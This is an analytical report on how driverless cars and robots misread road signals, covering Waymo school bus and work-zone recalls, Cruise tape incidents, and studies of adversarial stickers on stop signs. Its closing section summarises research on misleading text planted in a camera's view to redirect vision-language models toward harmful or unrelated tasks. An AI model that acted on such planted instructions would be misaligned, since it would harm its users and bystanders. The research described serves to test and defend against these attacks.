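On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query (RQ26006) to find out whether the software update was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. In its notice, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says that most of those it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update.

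This shows that the update did not end the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem got worse. Waymo's cars had the faulty software for only about nine weeks, from mid-September until the update was complete in mid-November, while the period after the update lasted almost a year. If both periods had the same number of incidents, the weekly rate would have fallen by roughly three quarters, even leaving out the summer holidays. "A majority" could also mean anything from just over half to nearly all.

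The notice suggests that many more incidents happened after the update than the public knows about. Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November 2025, nearly all of them presumably from before the update was complete. If NHTSA counted all of these, it must have found about as many more from after it, and the district had reported only about five of those by mid-January. However, the agency may count differently. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which is based on the full filing, notes that the filing lists only eight citations from Austin and marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

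Waymo replied that its cars now behave significantly better around school buses and had received no citations since March. Every Austin school bus has cameras, so several months of term without a citation there would be good evidence of improvement, but the same record in places without cameras would mean very little. *Increasing School Bus Stop-Arm Compliance* (2025), a study for Minnesota's transport department, estimated that 96% to 99% of violations in the state went unreported in 2023 and that only 0.4% to 1.6% of violators received a citation. Reporting one violation took bus companies about an hour.

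Investigators have two well-supported causes so far: the planning error, which Waymo has admitted and described in detail, and the remote assistant's wrong answer, which the NTSB has documented. Neither explains why some cars went past without slowing, and nobody has said publicly how many of the later incidents involved a remote assistant. Waymo's cars have also failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, which was one reason the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in late November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

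### How often human drivers pass stopped buses

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. In a one-day survey during the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 bus drivers across the United States reported 56,024 illegal passes, about one for every two drivers. School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'* reports the survey organisers' projection of more than 38.4 million illegal passes over a whole school year for all US school buses.

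Waymo says that its November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its critics say that they are far worse. To settle this, one would need the same rate for both:

rate of illegal passing = illegal passes / encounters with a stopped bus showing its signals.

Austin's cameras had recorded a little over 7,000 illegal passes by mid-January, 24 of them by Waymos. These totals leave out drivers who stopped and waited, so they can't be used to calculate the share of vehicles that passed illegally.

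Critics have instead divided violations by the number of vehicles. Koopman estimated that Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so 24 violations came to 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly 1 per 100 human drivers. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* puts Waymo's rate at 65 times that of other vehicles, with one violation for every four Waymos and one for every 263 other vehicles. The two estimates differ by a factor of two on the size of Waymo's fleet, and by even more on the human rate.

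Both also leave out how far each car drives. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at two million miles a week for an estimated 2,000 cars, or about 1,000 miles per car. That is four or five times the weekly distance of a typical American car. If encounters with school buses rise in proportion to distance, Koopman's twelvefold gap shrinks to about two and a half or three. It might shrink further because robotaxis spend more of their time on city streets where school buses stop. But commuters do much of their driving when children travel to school, which would widen the gap again. The data are consistent with Waymos being somewhat worse than human drivers or about as good, and can't confirm the company's claim that they are better.

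Koopman also makes an argument that does not depend on the denominator. About 98% of people who received a citation in Austin in the first semester did not get a second one, but Waymo kept getting citations after it had announced a fix. Each driver has to learn from their own fine, whereas Waymo's cars share their software, so one correction should in principle reach every car at once. It is therefore fair to expect the company to improve faster than thousands of separate drivers.

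Even the figures for human drivers depend heavily on who is counting. Texas bus drivers reported an average of 1.3 illegal passes per bus on one day in April 2024, according to TexEdNews' *Stopped Texas School Buses Were Illegally Passed an Average of 1.3 Times*. Austin's camera total of 7,000 passes, over 519 buses and about 85 school days, comes to 0.16 per bus per day, about an eighth as many. Some of the difference may be real, since Austin has fined drivers for years and other Texas districts may have busier roads. But bus drivers count from memory while watching children, and the camera total may include only cases clear enough for a citation.

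Waymo often answers questions about school buses with its overall crash record, which is based on comparable rates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers in the same places. In Austin, the rate for all crashes was 4% higher, but the sample was small. These figures are little help in judging how safely the cars behave around school buses, because most illegal passes do not end in a crash. A car could pass every stopped school bus and still have a good crash record if no child stepped in front of it.

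In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. That count would supply the missing number for the robotaxis, but it does not appear to be public. For human drivers, the number would have to come from bus cameras that also counted the vehicles that stopped.

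## Barrier tape, cones, chains and hand signals

Barrier tape and cones are much plainer than a school bus's stop arm, which has flashing lights and the word "stop" on it, so drivers have to supply most of the meaning. Plastic tape could not stop a bicycle, but people stop at it because they assume that someone closed the road for a reason. A cone is less than half a metre wide, but a row of cones closes a whole lane because drivers see the row as a line and stay out of the gaps. A car could easily drive through these gaps. On a road with a 65 mph limit, the US manual on traffic signs advises crews to leave no more than 130 feet (40 m) between cones along a closed lane.

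A machine can misread these signals because its sensors barely detect a thin object, or because it detects the object but doesn't recognize its meaning. Better sensors would help with tape and chains, but a car that detects two cones must also recognize that the space between them is closed.

### How much of a thin barrier a sensor picks up

Bell's formula from the orchard robot gives the distance within which a lidar beam is certain to hit a reflective strip. It also works for a horizontal tape or chain, with the thickness of the tape or chain in place of the strip's width. The table uses illustrative sizes and assumes lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart vertically and a camera with 25.6 pixels per degree.

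| Object | Thickness or height | Lidar certain to hit it within | Height in the camera image at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead wire | 1.2 cm | 3 m | 0.9 pixels |
| Chain | 3 cm | 9 m | 2.2 pixels |
| Barrier tape | 7.5 cm | 21 m | 5.5 pixels |
| Traffic cone | 70 cm | 200 m | 51 pixels |

A car at 40 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 18 m to stop. On these assumptions it could stop for the tape but not for the chain. A real lidar would often do better, because a beam may happen to hit the object from farther away, and a sagging chain crosses several beams.

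Lidar software often drops isolated points because rain and exhaust fumes also produce them, so it can discard a chain that the sensor registered as a single point. Tape also flutters like a plastic bag, and a car that braked hard for every plastic bag would be dangerous. Cones are large enough to avoid both problems.

### Caution tape and fallen wires in San Francisco

On the evening of 21 March 2023, yellow caution tape closed a San Francisco street to keep people away from overhead transit wires that a storm had brought down. Two driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, drove through the tape, and one became entangled in the wires, according to SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), a filing by the city's transport and planning agencies.

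According to the filing, the cars "were unable to detect" the tape. But the city could only observe the cars from outside, and The Drive reported more cautiously that they either ignored the tape or could not detect it. The sensors may have recorded too little of the tape, or they may have recorded it clearly and the software classed it as harmless debris. Cruise's statement to ABC7 News doesn't settle the question. The company said that because of the storm damage some of its cars had "briefly entered areas with downed trees or power lines", and that it had sent teams to remove those that could not drive on.

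The filing describes two other incidents. At 4:42 the next morning, a Cruise car entered a construction zone that workers had coned off, a few blocks from the fallen wires. On 19 May, another drove through police tape into an active crime scene. Cones are easy to detect, so the construction zone incident suggests that Cruise's cars had trouble with more than thin material. But the city collected these failures to oppose Cruise's expansion, and its filing doesn't include how often the cars stopped correctly at tape or cones.

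The City and County of San Francisco asked driverless car companies to make their cars better at perceiving caution tape, cones and wires, and to set up exclusion zones around emergency sites faster (*Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, slides for a state meeting, August 2023). An exclusion zone on the car's map works even if the car can't recognise tape at all, but only after someone has told the company about the emergency.

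Cruise recalled 300 cars after one of them hit the back of a bus two days after the tape incident. The tape incident does not appear to have led to a recall of its own. Cruise never published a technical explanation of what it changed, and is unlikely to do so now because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's collisions with chains and gates

A chain across the entrance to a car park means the same as tape, but it also physically blocks the way. People can miss a chain too, but they often notice the posts at either end first and guess that something hangs between them. A detector that looks only for the chain can't do this.

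Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers the software on 1,212 driverless cars. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo told the agency about nine more, which happened between February and December 2024. None of the 16 collisions caused an injury.

Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. That could mean a failure of sensing, recognition or decision-making, and the company left the field for the cause blank. Thinness could plausibly explain the collisions with chains, but it is a weaker explanation for a solid gate, which has much more surface to reflect lidar pulses. NHTSA described the obstacles as "stationary and semi-stationary", so some of the collisions may have involved gates that moved after the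 car had judged the way clear.

Waymo's remedy was a software update released on 7 November 2024 and installed across the fleet by 26 December. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no rate from before or after it. The last listed collision was on 11 December, during the rollout, so the car may have been running either version. Waymo decided on the recall in May 2025 to meet its reporting obligations, more than four months after the whole fleet had the update, so the recall changed nothing in the cars.

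### Cones and closed lanes on the freeway

The work-zone cases of 2026 are harder to attribute to the sensors, because freeway closures use large signs and rows of cones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. According to Waymo, the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

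A month later, on 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone and/or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second fault resembles the one in Waymo's school bus recall, where a reasonable rule also overrode a more important one. A car with this fault could detect every cone and still drive into the works. If its software treats each cone as an obstacle to steer around, it would treat 40 m of empty road between two cones as a clear path.

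Five of the 13 events happened on one day and seven on another. If each day's events happened at a single site, the 13 entries represent only three closures. That is plausible because the cars share their software, so a layout that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, made a similar point about Cruise in 2023, arguing that one car's error could count as 200 if 200 others would have made it.

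Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and updated them between 16 and 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car *may* be in one, which seems wise because slowing down doesn't require certainty. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote assistants do more if a car enters one. The company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and passenger rides returned gradually from late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

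Despite the update, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". A spokesman told KQED that the new incidents followed the corrective actions taken after May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every market and continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

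Waymo said the November construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It has not published their cause, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and gave them too little weight. Outsiders also can't tell how much the June update helped, because nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly.

The company's crash record doesn't fill that gap, just as it didn't for school buses. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also says that the software changes constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven with older versions.

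### Cones that kept robotaxis from moving

In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco produced the opposite failure by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo driverless taxis. The cars turned on their hazard lights and stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. The protesters, a group called Safe Street Rebel, opposed the expansion of driverless taxis. Waymo called the protest vandalism, and the state still approved the expansion in August.

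A cone on the road marks a place that drivers should not enter, but a human driver who found one on the bonnet would know it had no such meaning there and would get out and remove it. The cars may have stopped because their software identified the cone correctly and treated the road ahead as closed, applying the convention where it made no sense. Or they may have stopped simply because something was touching them or blocking a sensor, in which case it did not matter that the object was a cone. Stopping is a sensible response to an unexplained object against the car, but the cars could not resolve the situation themselves and blocked the street while they waited for help.

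A company could make its software less responsive to cones, but the cars would then presumably enter more work zones. It would be better for the software to use context. A long diagonal row of cones behind a sign and near people in vests is strong evidence of a closure, while a single cone that moves with the car is very weak evidence.

### Fire, crash and police scenes

Emergency crews seldom have time to lay out a row of cones, so drivers have to judge the scene from cues such as hoses, parked engines and people running. By the end of May 2023, San Francisco's fire department had submitted 18 written reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, most of them about Cruise. In one case that January, a Cruise car drove into a fire scene, and a firefighter could stop it only by banging on its bonnet and smashing a window.

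Other companies have since had similar incidents. In July 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all its driverless cars after one drove into a fire scene on 20 June. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* (Barmann, 2026) reports that smoke obscured the scene, so poor sensor data may have contributed. Firefighters put out cones after the car had driven in, according to Carscoops' *Firefighters Had To Cone Off The Fire* (2026). People would normally treat thick smoke as a warning, even if they couldn't see through it.

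The same month, NHTSA said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Tape still seems to cause trouble. *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) describes a Waymo that drove through police tape at a crash investigation in November. That is one report from a small local outlet, and it does not establish what the car detected.

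Another incident that contributed to California's freeway ban happened on 6 November, when a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back, using their cars as the barrier instead of tape or cones. Video shows the attempt but not the reason for it. Software that had not learned the convention might treat a patrol car as any slow vehicle with free road beside it.

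### Flaggers' and police hand signals

A flagger is a road worker who directs traffic past a work zone. Flaggers usually hold a paddle that reads "stop" on one side and "slow" on the other, and often signal with their free hand. Police officers may use only their arms. A raised palm means stop, and a sweep of the arm means go. These signals override traffic lights and signs, so the law requires a car to stop for an officer's raised palm even when the light is green.

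To follow a hand signal, a driver has to work out whether the person has the authority to direct traffic, whether the signal is meant for their lane or the one beside it, and what the movement means. Drivers judge authority from a uniform, a vest or where the person stands. To read the movement, they have to watch it over time, because an arm halfway through a "go" sweep can look just like an arm raised to stop traffic. A detector that processes one frame at a time can't distinguish the two, for the same reason that it can't use biological motion to recognise a pedestrian.

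California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, called concerns about hand signals serious before driverless taxis were common. SFMTA reports that on 11 March 2023 a traffic officer resorted to standing in front of a driverless Cruise car to try to stop it. Waymo still had problems with hand signals when it recalled its whole driverless fleet in November 2026.

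Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer tested how well general-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, interpret such gestures in their 2025 study *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* They collected one set of videos with acted gestures and another from real traffic, including signals such as "stop" and "reverse", and gave the models no special training. They scored the classifications with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true gestures it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39, while a baseline that used experts' descriptions of the same gestures scored 0.70.

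The gap shows that these models were not ready to follow a police officer's hand signals. The experts also scored well below perfect, which suggests that some gestures are ambiguous even to careful observers, or that the scoring lost part of what the experts described. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and a robotaxi company can train its software specifically on gestures, so the scores don't show how well a Waymo reads a raised palm today. An average score wouldn't be enough to judge that anyway, because mistaking "stop" for "go" may make a car drive at the officer, while the opposite mistake holds up traffic.

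## Altered road signs that people still read correctly

Printed alterations can make software misread road signs. Regulators fix the shapes, colours and wording of signs, which should make them much easier for software to read than a police officer's arm signals. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tested four image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of types. The classifiers correctly identified 96% to 99% of unaltered German road signs, but only 50% to 67% when the signs carried printed alterations designed to mislead software.

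Researchers call this kind of alteration a physical adversarial attack, meaning a deliberate change to a real object that makes a machine misperceive it, usually while people still see it correctly. The camera records the altered sign clearly, so the failure is in recognition.

### Why people and classifiers disagree

Drivers can recognize a defaced stop sign by its red color, its octagonal shape, its position at a junction where they expect one, and the word itself, which is usually readable even if something covers part of a letter. Losing one of these clues does little harm because the others still identify the sign.

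Like an object detector, a classifier scores each type of sign and outputs the type with the highest score. It can learn to rely on any pattern that separates the types in its training pictures, including small patterns that a person would never use. A close crop of the sign also removes the junction, so the classifier can't use the sign's location.

A deliberate alteration does more damage than random dirt partly because it makes many small effects point in the same direction. Suppose that 1,000 pixels change, and each change shifts the gap between the "stop" score and a wrong score by 0.01. The shifts add up to 10 if they all favour the wrong answer, but typically to only about 0.3 if their directions are random, because they mostly cancel out. Real classifiers are more complicated than this, but a designed alteration works in a similar way.

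Classifiers can also make mistakes after changes that nobody designed to mislead them. MohajerAnsari and colleagues randomly resized clean pictures and filled in the border, which would hardly affect a person's ability to recognize them. Accuracy fell by 22 percentage points for two classifiers and by 3 to 4 points for the other two.

The visual differences that help people tell signs apart also give machines some protection. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports that making a model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign was the hardest of three changes, probably because the two signs look so different. On German signs, the best success rate for that change was 76%, compared with at least 96% for the other two.

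### The stop-sign stickers of 2018

The best-known experiment on altered signs is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018). The team trained two classifiers on public collections of sign photographs, then put graffiti-like stickers on a real stop sign to try to make the first classifier label it "speed limit 45".

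In the laboratory, the team photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance (1.5 to 12 m) and angle, and the classifier misclassified it every time. For the drive-by test, a car with a smartphone camera approached the sign from about 75 m at up to 32 km/h. The classifier labeled the sign "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled frames, but it labeled an unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame. Stickers designed for the second classifier succeeded in 80% of the laboratory pictures and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

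The first classifier often had low confidence in its answers. In four of the 15 laboratory pictures, the wrong answer scored below 0.5, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would have discarded it. That would not have helped much, because the car would still not have recognized the stop sign.

The experiment's main limit is that the team attacked its own classifiers, with full access to their inner workings. The team also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With a looser, partly random crop, the first classifier labeled the sign "speed limit 45" about 70% of the time and mislabeled it about 90% of the time overall.

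A car's software has to find a sign before it can read it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used object detectors on the pictures and videos from an early version of the experiment. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argue that a detector never places its box exactly around a sign, so the alteration's size and position keep changing. Cropping the sign by hand removes most of that variation.

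Their word "currently" proved necessary, because Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to one of the two detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported the first successful attack on a commercial sign reader in a car.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

A successful attack on one car doesn't show how vulnerable cars are in general. The best evidence on that comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), in which Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They name five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't disclose which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

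The team reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign from software. They designed each attack using two publicly available detectors, without knowledge of the software in the cars, and applied it to a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. The four cars then drove past the signs at 8 km/h on the roof of a parking garage, three times for each combination. All four read the unaltered signs every time.

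| Car | Stop-sign attacks that worked | Speed-limit attacks that worked | Keeps a sign in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0 of 6 | not supported | No |
| Car 2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3 | not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4 | not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked. In the original papers, the same attacks had succeeded an average of 52% of the time against software they were not designed for. The attack with the highest published rate, 90%, failed on all four cars.

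Despite the low average, Car 2 missed the stop sign in every run with two of the six alterations. One of those two was the detector version of the sticker method from 2018. Its designers had reported that it transferred to other software only 19% of the time, so the published rates were poor predictors, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

With three runs per combination, zero successes can rule out only success rates above about 63%, at 95% confidence. However, every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. If many of the true rates were in the middle, some combinations should have given mixed results.

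Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it includes every car sold by all five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign that was no longer in view. To test this, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking rarely keeps a detection for more than about three seconds, but these systems kept the sign in memory until the car passed its position.

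This makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single correct reading on the way is enough for the car. It also makes it easier to fake one, because a single false reading is enough too. Suppose the approach contains m moments at which the system could store a sign, and the attack succeeds at each moment with probability x. In simplified form, the team's model is

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ,

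chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

If a car has a 50% chance of recognizing a sign at each of five moments, and one recognition is enough, it misses a real sign in about 3% of approaches and accepts a fake one in about 97%.

The team used the full version of the model to re-evaluate the three hiding attacks on the detectors they were designed for. The attacks' average success rates per video frame were 57%, 87% and 48%, but their estimated chances of hiding the sign for a whole approach were only 7%, 45% and 5%.

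These estimates are probably too low because the model multiplies the chances as if each moment were independent. An alteration that fools a detector at one moment will often fool it at the next, since the picture has hardly changed.

The slow driving also gave the cars more time to detect the signs. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 8 km/h, but less than four at 50 km/h. If the system could store a sign once per second, an attack with a 90% chance of preventing this each time would hide the sign in about 10% of the slow approaches and about 66% of the fast ones. The attacks' failures on the parking garage roof are therefore weaker evidence of safety at road speeds than they first appear.

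Memory can't fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks. Car 1 had no such memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, and the only car that missed a sign did have it. Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be one major factor, but they had no access to the cars' software and could not test other factors.

Later work fits the prediction that faking is easier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, made images designed to look like ordinary roadside graphics to people but like signs to software. Commercial sign readers from two leading car brands classified them as signs 97% of the time. In a simulation of a complete driving system, the car made an unnecessary emergency stop in every run. Two members of this team also worked on the tests of the four cars, so replication by another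 group would be valuable.

Cars are commonly required to detect a sign several times before acting, which also protects them against fake signs. *AdROD* (2026) simulates a car that begins to stop only after it has detected a stop sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them in a row. But this rule makes a real sign easier to hide, because an attack no longer has to suppress every detection. The sign also appears in fewer frames at high speed, and one version of the defence tested in the simulation then had trouble tracking the altered sign.

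### Newer models

In 2026, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested more modern classifiers than those in the sticker experiment, but these still misread many altered signs. The team had designed the alterations for an older classifier and did not adapt them to the new ones. Simulated shadows, positioned to mislead software, reduced accuracy to 57–71%, and simulated light effects to 71–76%.

As a remedy, the team trained the classifiers with written descriptions of each sign, such as its shape, border and colours, so that they would depend more on the features people use. This raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points on the printed alterations and by 3 to 12.5 points on the shadows. It was the only one of ten defences that helped in every test, but most of the accuracy loss remained. On the printed alterations, for example, the weakest classifier improved from about 50% to 55%.

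Vision-language models (VLMs) may withstand visual attacks better than conventional networks. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on signs, lanes and vehicles. Under attack, the conventional networks lost 33% to 74% of their accuracy, while VLMs fine-tuned for driving lost less than 8% on average.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), from the same university, report contrary evidence in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They designed misleading images for each of three vision-language driving models and displayed them on roadside advertising panels in a simulator. At a crossing, for example, the images were meant to make the model recommend driving on towards a pedestrian. An image designed for one model kept 73% to 91% of its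 effect on another.

The two results are compatible if VLMs resist attacks designed for other kinds of software but not attacks designed for VLMs. The 2026 images were also on advertisements instead of road signs, and nobody tested them outdoors. Still, the attacks transferred between models, so a second VLM may not be an independent check on the first.

### Wear, dirt and graffiti

Most signs that look wrong are old or damaged. Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025), in *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, used lidar to estimate how much light 462 signs in Columbia, Missouri, would return at night. They flagged 68 of them, about 15%, for immediate replacement. The framework also grades fading, dents, graffiti and overhanging branches in daylight. The team designed it to help agencies maintain signs and did not test whether a car would misread the damaged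 ones.

The team's data collection suggests why damage might cause trouble. The team gathered pictures of 647 signs without visible damage and only 89 with damage. To balance the training set, it had to add 317 pictures from a public collection and digitally damage another 300. A carmaker that only records what its cars pass could easily end up with the same imbalance, leaving its software few examples of damaged stop signs to learn from.

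The 2026 classifier tests come closest to a measured comparison. A mild smoothing filter, which blurs edges, reduced accuracy on clean signs by 3 to 5 points, while the printed alterations reduced accuracy by 33 to 46 points. Blur does not closely resemble rust or graffiti, but a gap this large fits the idea that random changes mostly cancel out.

Graffiti may be worse than blur because it can cover the part of a sign that matters most. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test that covers UK signs by different amounts. Covering a sign from the bottom up leaves the upper text visible until only about 30% of the sign remains, whereas random blocks can hide any part of the sign. The percentage covered therefore does not by itself predict whether people or machines can still read a sign.

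Eykholt and colleagues showed a photograph of real graffiti next to their altered sign, but their experiments compared the stickers only with a clean sign. Random stickers of the same size would have been a better control. If those also caused many errors, the classifiers' main problem would be ordinary vandalism, which is already common in cities.

### The dispute over practical importance

Security researchers who take these attacks seriously stress that they are cheap and easy to deny. The changes to a stop sign can look like graffiti, so a passer-by has no reason to suspect an attack. The attacker doesn't need access to the car, and Car 2 shows that an attack designed on public software can work every time on a commercial product.

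Sceptics point out that anyone who wants cars to run a stop sign can simply remove it. This takes no knowledge of software and affects every car that depends on seeing the sign, so an attacker who wants to cause chaos quickly has little reason to alter the sign instead. But removal also endangers human drivers, and people who know the junction would probably notice and report it. An attacker who wants to avoid attention might prefer an altered sign that people still read correctly, since it could stay up for months while misleading only some machines.

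Maps are another possible safeguard, since a detailed map could show a stop sign at a junction even if the car's camera missed it. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no mention of any source of sign information besides the camera. This safeguard therefore applies more to robotaxis than to ordinary cars, and even a good map can lack the temporary signs at a work zone.

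Extra sensors help less with signs than with pedestrians. A lidar can measure a sign's outline, but the campus shuttle in Texas showed that it is hard to tell signs apart by outline. Running a second program on the same camera's images may be more useful. In a trial for *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached an altered stop sign from 50 m. The object detector missed the sign at 25 m and 20 m, but another model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found it. The system detected the attack because the two models disagreed. However, the alteration targeted only the object detector, and a more determined attacker would try to fool both.

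Repeated views of a sign and later steps in the software can also correct a mistake. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail had no effect on the complete driving system. Any claim about danger on the road therefore requires a test of the whole car.

The consequences also depend on how the car responds to the sign and whether anyone is driving. In many ordinary cars, sign recognition only puts a symbol on the dashboard, and an attentive driver can still read the sign. The risk is greater if the car brakes or changes speed in response, and greatest in a robotaxi with no driver. Wang and colleagues tested no robotaxis, so their results can't show whether maps and extra sensors would make up for the missing driver.

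People have found easier ways to stop a robotaxi than altering road signs. In the autumn of 2026, a man in Denver trapped Waymos with ordinary traffic cones, according to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026).

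## Warnings and signs read by robots that understand text

Altered road signs cause errors when software misreads them, but a robot controlled by a vision-language model (VLM) can also fail after reading a sign correctly, because it has to decide whether to act on the words. If a user tells the robot to put a toy in a box, and a handwritten note beside the toy warns that the paint is wet, the robot should heed the note despite the instruction. But if a picture on the wall contains the word "stop", the robot should carry on with its task.

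Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this difficulty trust boundary confusion. Ordinary software can receive its user's commands through one channel and outside data through another, so its designers know which to trust. But a robot's camera picks up genuine warnings, advertisements and practical jokes through the same channel as everything else the robot needs to see.

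### Why no blanket rule works

An image shows what a sign looks like but not who put it up or whether they had the authority to. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign that tells drivers to turn right. Signs with identical lettering might lead drivers around a roadblock, point to a car park, or be the work of someone who wants to send a car off a cliff.

People use context to tell these cases apart, such as whether there is a roadblock and whether the sign is bolted to a post or taped to a bin. A VLM could use the same clues, but they aren't proof, since anyone can print an official-looking notice.

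Chang and colleagues tested the simple rule of ignoring all text in the scene. They added a filter that removed any visible instructions before an image-editing program based on GPT-4o made its plan. The program then followed none of the misleading text and none of the genuine warnings.

The opposite rule is to trust every sign. In *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026) gave the VLM on a four-legged walking robot at ETH Zurich written instructions to follow any sign in the image. On a campus course, the robot left a gravel path at a sign about road works and returned at a sign marking their end. It also avoided stepping on some metal cans next to a sign warning that they were explosive. The cans were presumably harmless, so the demonstration also shows that the robot would obey a false sign, which anyone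 could write to keep it off a path.

### How seven models responded to real and false notices

Most earlier research tested only misleading text, so a model that ignored every sign would look perfectly safe. For each picture, Chang and colleagues wrote ordinary user instructions, helpful cues that should override them, and misleading cues that should not. The helpful cues included a notice that a microwave was out of use and a warning that the paint on a table was wet. The misleading cues told the model to do something harmful or to switch to an unrelated task.

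The team built 100 tests for robots that handle household objects and 250 for image-editing programs, each pairing an instruction with a cue. In the image-editing tests, the helpful cues were copyright notices and requests not to alter the picture. In both sets, the cues were captions that the team added to a corner of the image, so they looked less like part of the scene than a note taped to a table would.

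The seven models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models. Each one produced a plan made up of steps such as "grab" and "place". The team compared this plan with the one that the user wanted and the one that the cue called for, using the order of the steps, the words they shared and their overall meaning. In simplified form,

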